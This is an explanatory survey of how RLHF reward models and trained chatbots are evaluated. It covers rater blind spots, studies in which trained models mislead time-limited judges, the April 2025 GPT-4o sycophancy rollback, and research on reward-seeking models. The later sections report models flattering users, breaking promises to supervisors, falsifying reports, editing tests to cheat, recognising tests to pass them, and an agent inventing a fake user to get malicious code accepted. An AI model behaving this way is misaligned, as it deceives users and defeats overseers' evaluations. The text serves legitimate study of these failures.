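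Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*, criticise earlier work for using the hidden reward to stop training or pick the best checkpoint. Their method learns from a single recorded run and rewards the agent for getting within one step of a state in that run. They found that this surrogate reward correlates significantly with the hidden reward, and they propose keeping the checkpoint with the highest surrogate reward. However, they needed the hidden reward to measure this correlation, so a user with a new task would have to assume that it still holds there.

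A common way to choose a checkpoint for a robot is to measure how accurately it predicts the expert's actions in held-out recordings. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) identifies two problems with averaging the prediction errors. A robot can recover from some errors but not others, and after a serious error it will no longer be in the situations the rest of the recording shows.

RACE gives a prediction full marks if it differs from the recorded action by no more than successful runs differ from one another in similar situations. Beyond that threshold, the mark falls exponentially. RACE then keeps a running product of the marks along the recording, so one serious error lowers the product from that point on. The final score is the average of this running product.

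Suppose a recording has ten steps. Policy A predicts nine of them perfectly but misses the third by four times the threshold. Policy B misses every step by 0.8 of the threshold. A has the lower average error, at 0.4 of the threshold compared with 0.8 for B. With a single kind of action, A's mark on the third step is $e^{-3} = 0.05$, so its running product is 1 for the first two steps and 0.05 for the other eight, which averages 0.24. B never exceeds the threshold, so it scores 1. RACE therefore ranks a policy that is always slightly off above one that makes a single large error, such as dropping the object.

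Kim and colleagues ranked 12 checkpoints from each training run on eight simulated tasks and compared the rankings with the robots' actual success rates.

| Recordings used for the check | Rank correlation, RACE | Rank correlation, average validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Successful runs by policies | 0.79 | −0.10 |
| Successful runs by policies, with noise | 0.78 | −0.47 |

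In the last row, the ranking by validation loss would have been more accurate if reversed. RACE's rankings also correlated positively with success on real robots.

State divergence and RACE both need recordings of successful behaviour, which preference learning usually lacks. A chatbot developer could collect some excellent answers, but two excellent answers to the same question may share almost no sentences, so distance from a recorded answer is a poor measure of quality. RACE also only has to handle the recorded way of doing a task, whereas people often use preference learning to get behaviour that nobody can demonstrate.

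### How far tests on known rewards carry over

Testing these checks on tasks with a known reward is valid if those tasks resemble the ones where the reward is unknown. Doctors do the same when they evaluate a blood test on patients whose diagnosis was confirmed by surgery, then use it on patients who have not had surgery. But the games and robots here differ from tasks that need RLHF. Their rewards fit in a few lines of code, and most labels came from those rewards without error, whereas tasks that need RLHF involve raters who disagree and qualities that no one can program. The spacecraft study comes closest to real use because a person supplied the preferences, but a simple rule still decided whether a landing had succeeded.

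Negative results generalize better than positive ones. If an ensemble misses errors that its members share when the labels are clean, messier labels are unlikely to help. A bound's success in Beam Rider shows only that it can work, but if it ranks an idle policy above the best one in Breakout, a developer can expect similar mistakes wherever good behaviour looks different from the training data.

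Of these checks, inspection depends least on past tests. If deleting the goal raises the reward, the developer learns something about this particular reward model, regardless of the results for other models. A coefficient of 0.8 or a certain amount of disagreement means little by itself, because the developer can't judge whether it is good enough without knowing what kind of policy such a number usually leads to. So far, that knowledge comes almost entirely from games and simulated robots.

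The checks also have settings, such as the penalty for disagreement, the assumed consistency of the rater, the number of ranked policies in PPAC and the threshold in RACE. A developer who uses the published values is relying on choices that researchers made on tasks with a known reward. If the developer changes them for a new task, there is no true score to show whether the check has improved. One precaution is to fix the settings and the passing mark before looking at any candidate reward model. Otherwise, a developer who tries enough combinations will eventually find one under which their preferred model passes.

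## Human judgement of trained systems, before and after release

Before releasing a new system, developers usually have people or another language model compare its answers with those of an older system. Unlike any check on the reward model, this tests the behaviour that users will get.

OpenAI set the pattern with its 2020 work on summaries, which Gehrmann credits with popularising PPO for text generation. People compared the trained model's summaries with human-written ones. Contractors later preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time.

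Companies now combine several kinds of judgement. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI reviews a ChatGPT update. The company runs the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talk to it at length, in what they call "vibe checks". Safety tests can block a launch, though in 2025 they mostly looked for harm a malicious user could do. Finally, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how much they use the product.

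### How approval can rise without better answers

When people approve a larger share of a chatbot's answers after training, the answers may have improved, or people may be accepting more wrong ones. As with an automatic judge, you can't tell which from the approval rate alone.

Training can make judges accept more wrong answers because the reward model learned from people with the same weaknesses as the judges. If raters trust confident wording, the reward model rewards it, the policy learns to use it, and the judges trust the policy more. The judges and the reward model then share an error, as a gold reward model and its proxy do when they have the same bias. New judges who resemble the raters won't remove this error. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of unfamiliar contractors almost as well as those of the contractors it had learned from, which suggests that the new contractors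 would overlook much the same things.

### What raters overlook

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, examined which faults affect people's ratings. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, and the researchers estimated how much each kind lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, far more than false statements or misrepresentations of the source material did.

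To test raters' attention, some of the texts answered a different prompt from the one on the screen. Raters passed the test, scoring these texts lower over 97% of the time. But the error checkers also reported more false statements and self-contradictions in them, although neither kind of error depends on the prompt. People who dislike an answer overall apparently find errors in it that aren't there, so asking raters about each quality separately doesn't guarantee that they judge each one independently.

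In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make language models write either assertively or cautiously, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own checks of a sample of the texts. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers knew the experiment's purpose, so their labels are not a perfect reference.

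Ratings of quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, though this may be because good answers sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on many human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality rating. This is weak evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness, because it rests on one model that differed from the others in many ways.

### Judges with a time limit

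*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Three to five readers with no time limit had already settled the correct answer. In the second, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all its tests, 34 on average.

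For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too little human data to train one for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their human judges, who had written only two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward correlated at 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two judges.

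After training, 35 freelancers judged answers to the questions and had three minutes for each. Ten students judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. The judges did not know whether an answer came from before or after training and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before / after | Wrong answers accepted, before / after |
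|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

The last column covers only the problems the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of correct answers barely changed in any row. In the first row, the judges ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

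If we assume that correctness did not change, the table also shows roughly where the extra approval came from. Each additional approval raises the error rate if the answer is wrong and lowers it if the answer is correct, so the contribution of wrong answers is half the sum of the increases in approval and error rate. For programming, that is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14.3 points, so the whole gain in approval came from wrong programs. In the first row, wrong answers added 10.8 points and correct answers took away 4.8, because the judges also became more likely to reject correct answers.

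Judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. But the later programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test that a judge wrote. One such program passed 27% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58%, and judges could easily see its error. When answering questions, the trained model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

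Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. This is direct evidence that success on planted faults may not carry over to faults that arise in training.

### Doubts about the experiment

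In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the original paper's code and found that the training left out most of the information needed to answer the questions. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models received the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the story. The policy often couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't reward it for being right, so it could learn little besides how to persuade.

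When they repeated the training, the policy learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell.

They repeated only the Chatbot Arena version, used no human judges, and did not retrain on programming, where the code cut off about a third of the problems. Their results cast serious doubt on the claim that ordinary RLHF made these models misleading, but they don't show that people would have judged the repaired model correctly. The human results still show that people can read a passage, examine an argument about it for three minutes and accept a wrong answer. Reward models also score some chatbot answers without access to the facts,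 for example when a user asks about a document the reward model doesn't receive. How often this happens in commercial training is unknown.

### More judges, better judges and model judges

A developer might respond by having three people judge each answer and taking the majority verdict. This helps only if each judge is right more than half the time. Suppose judges err independently at the rates in the first row of the table. Before training, a majority of three accepts 37% of wrong answers, compared with 41% for a single judge. After training, the majority accepts 72%, compared with 65% for a single judge.

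More time is a better remedy, at least for these questions, because readers without a time limit supplied the reference answers. But the people whose judgements trained the first reward model had no time limit either, and careful labels don't help if the reward model can't use the information the labellers had.

Expert judges also need time to check carefully. Most of the freelancers described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, and the programming judges had experience with Python, but training the systems still increased both groups' errors. When Hosking and colleagues checked texts carefully themselves, they found more factual errors than crowdworkers did.

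A language model can also help judges by breaking a task into parts, criticising an answer or generating tests for a program. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers had rarely tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors. Generating tests looks promising for programming, where judges wrote only three to five tests and the full set had about 34. It would help less if the model writing the tests missed the same unusual cases as the model writing the program.

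Language models can also replace the human judges. They are fast and can check every answer, and earlier experiments found that simulated annotators ranked training methods much as crowdworkers did. But they have biases of their own, including a bias toward longer answers and sometimes toward answers from their own model family. The order of the answers may also affect the verdict, so a developer can show each pair in both orders and discard verdicts that change.

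A model judge's reliability depends on the task. Gehrmann tested GPT-4o on hard pairs of translations that people had already rated. For translations from English into Chinese, GPT-4o picked the better one 80% of the time, while a small 2022 metric built for translation did so 86% of the time. For translations from Chinese into English, GPT-4o was right 77% of the time and the metric 59%. A developer therefore needs human labels for each task before trusting a model judge on it, and those labels have the weaknesses already described.

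### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

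OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer account followed on 2 May. It says that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory, more recent data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

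An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0 and 1.0. If user feedback has 15% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, 0.85 to 0.66. A second change that moves another 15% of the weight to a signal with the same preference would also look safe if tested alone. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.70.

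OpenAI's offline tests looked fine, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test before release measured it. Hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it either, because some expert testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. Some did say that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite these testers' concerns because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

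Its first promises were to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, train the model away from sycophancy, let more users test models before release and give users more control over ChatGPT's personality. In the second account, the company also committed to:

- treating problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good;
- adding tests for sycophancy to its release process;
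- giving more weight to hands-on testing;
- trying some models on volunteers first; and
- announcing small updates along with their known limitations.

The A/B test was poor evidence because it measured almost the same thing as the new reward. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped both to train the model and to judge it. If users rate flattery highly in the moment, both the reward and the A/B test results go up. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside commentary, predicts that optimising for such feedback will keep producing sycophancy, and similar trouble wherever the best outcome for the typical user differs from the best average outcome. Reward models trained on comparisons have that problem too when a majority with a mild preference outvotes a minority with a much stronger one.

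The episode is weaker evidence about which part of the training was at fault. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the sycophancy disappeared. A thumbs-up is also a user's reaction to a single answer, whereas a preference comparison is often a paid rater's choice between two. Chandna and colleagues stress this difference. They accept that optimising for users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but don't think this shows that training on annotators' feedback does the same.

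The testers' unease proved right, but we can't tell how reliable such unease is because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out well. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI training, describes how hard it can be to work out what is odd about a model, and comments that "relying on qualitative judgments feels risky".

Whether the update failed depends on the standard used to judge it. Users in the A/B test preferred it, so it was an improvement by their immediate choices. OpenAI judged it a failure partly because its Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. A developer without such a document would have had less reason to overrule the users.

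### Models that act on what they think a grader rewards

All these checks rely on a system behaving the same way during a test as it does elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines models that may not. A reward-seeking model forms beliefs about what its grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards, and chooses its behaviour accordingly. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, the model looks the same as one that shares the developer's aims.

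To tell the two kinds of model apart, the researchers changed what a model believes. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents describing a world in which the grader wants one thing and another party, such as the company's leadership, wants the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If $R$ is how often a copy shows a behaviour $f$, then the measure is

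$$\text{gap} = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants the opposite}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader over the other party. The other party is needed because a model told only that graders like a certain coding style might infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the model has no described behaviour to copy.

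The researchers applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it.

| Saved version | Broke promise: grader wants the task done | Broke promise: grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
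| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A gap of 4.2 means that the belief about the grader multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by almost 70. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the change in its behaviour came from learning that the grader wanted honesty. It became honest even though it read in the same documents that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports.

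The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of tasks. On average, the late version sided with the grader more than the early version. The two versions differed much less on conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, so it is unlikely that the late version had merely become better at absorbing documents.

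To check the measure, they used two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained on coding tasks. Both models had learned to cheat by editing the tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the other, which Redwood thought had learned cheating less deeply, it rose from 2 to 15.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the saved versions had not received the safety training that a released model would get. If the method found no effect in a new model, the documents might have failed to change its beliefs. The grader in the documents was an automatic code grader. A policy could learn to model a preference-trained reward model in the same way, but the study did not test this.

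A reward-seeking model may do well in any test it recognises, which makes it hard to judge a trained system by testing it. Suppose an aligned model passes every test, and a reward-seeking one passes whenever it recognises the test and half the time otherwise. If the reward-seeking model never recognises a test, its chance of passing 20 in a row is about one in a million. If it recognises 90% of tests, the chance is 36%, and if it recognises 99%, the chance is 90%. At 99%, a developer who sees 20 passes can barely distinguish the two kinds of model.

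Asking the model directly doesn't solve this. When the researchers stated a conflict between grader and user in the prompt, some models identified it as a test. One reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only when the relevant thoughts appear there. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, where neither the prompt nor the model's written output mentioned grading.

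When a transcript is worrying, auditors at Anthropic ask whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there. The same questions apply to a reassuring transcript. Samples of real use avoid artificial test scenarios, but someone still has to judge them, and the GPT-4o users mostly liked the responses they saw.

### How long human judgement can keep up

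Paul Christiano led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons and recently joined OpenAI's board. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He and Geoffrey Hinton argued that RLHF trains systems to score well rather than to help, and that systems are learning to game the scoring. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, then invented a second user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was acceptable. He also warned that systems detect tests and adjust to what they think evaluators want (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

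The three-year figure is his own judgement, and no experiment described here could establish it. The results of Chandna and colleagues support a more hopeful view of RLHF itself, that some alarming findings come from faulty training setups that developers can find and repair. When they gave the policy and the reward model the full text of the story, the policy earned more reward by becoming more accurate. They still consider the danger plausible for future models.

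The two positions overlap for the near future. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano expects that fixing exploited rewards and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, though he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. The positions diverge over tasks that nobody can check. Chandna and colleagues could repair their experiment because the answer was in the story and fitted into the reward model's input. Judging a long research project or a large piece of software may require more information than any rater or reward model can take in.
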